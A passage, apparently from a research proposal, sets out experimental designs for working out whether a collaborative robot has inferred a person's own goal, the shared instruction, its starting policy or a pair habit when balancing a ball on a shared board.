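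The marks would also help to separate personal preferences from the instruction to keep the ball safe. Suppose the ball ends up an average of 3 cm from a person's own mark. If it is also about 3 cm from everyone else's marks, the robot may have learned only which positions are sensible on that board. If the other marks are 9 cm away, the robot has learned something about that person's preferences.

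A solo trial provides evidence of a participant's goal that doesn't depend on what they say. The participant moves the ball with the robot's side of the board on a passive support, and the researchers record where the ball settles. The board will handle differently without a partner, and the ball may be too hard to hold in some places alone, so a mismatch with the goal the robot inferred wouldn't prove the robot wrong. A close match would be good evidence that the robot was right, especially if half the participants did the solo trial first and half did it last.

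Changing partners tests whether the pair has formed a habit. Each person would work with several robots that use the same learning method but start from different policies, such as one that leans left and one that leans right. Different people would also work with robots that start from the same policy.

| What determines the resting place | Same person, different starting policy | Different person, same starting policy |
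|---|---|---|
| The person's own preference | Same place | Different place |
| The instruction and the board | Same place | Same place |
| The robot's starting policy | Different place | Same place |
| A habit of the pair | Different place | Different place |

Chance would also produce different places in both columns, so each pairing needs repeat runs to show how much the result varies by chance alone. People would have to work with the robots in random order, with breaks, because they may carry a habit from one partner to the next. Two people who happen to want the same thing would look as if they were following the instruction, which is another reason to collect private marks.

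None of these designs deals with the person who sits at an angle and misjudges the centre, because that person would make the same error alone and with every partner. Practice runs to a few assigned, marked spots would reveal this error as well as let the robot measure the person's $\beta$. If someone stops 2 cm to the left of every mark, the robot can shift the goals it later infers for them 2 cm to the right. The researchers would have to assume that people make the same errors when following an instruction as when pursuing a goal of their own.
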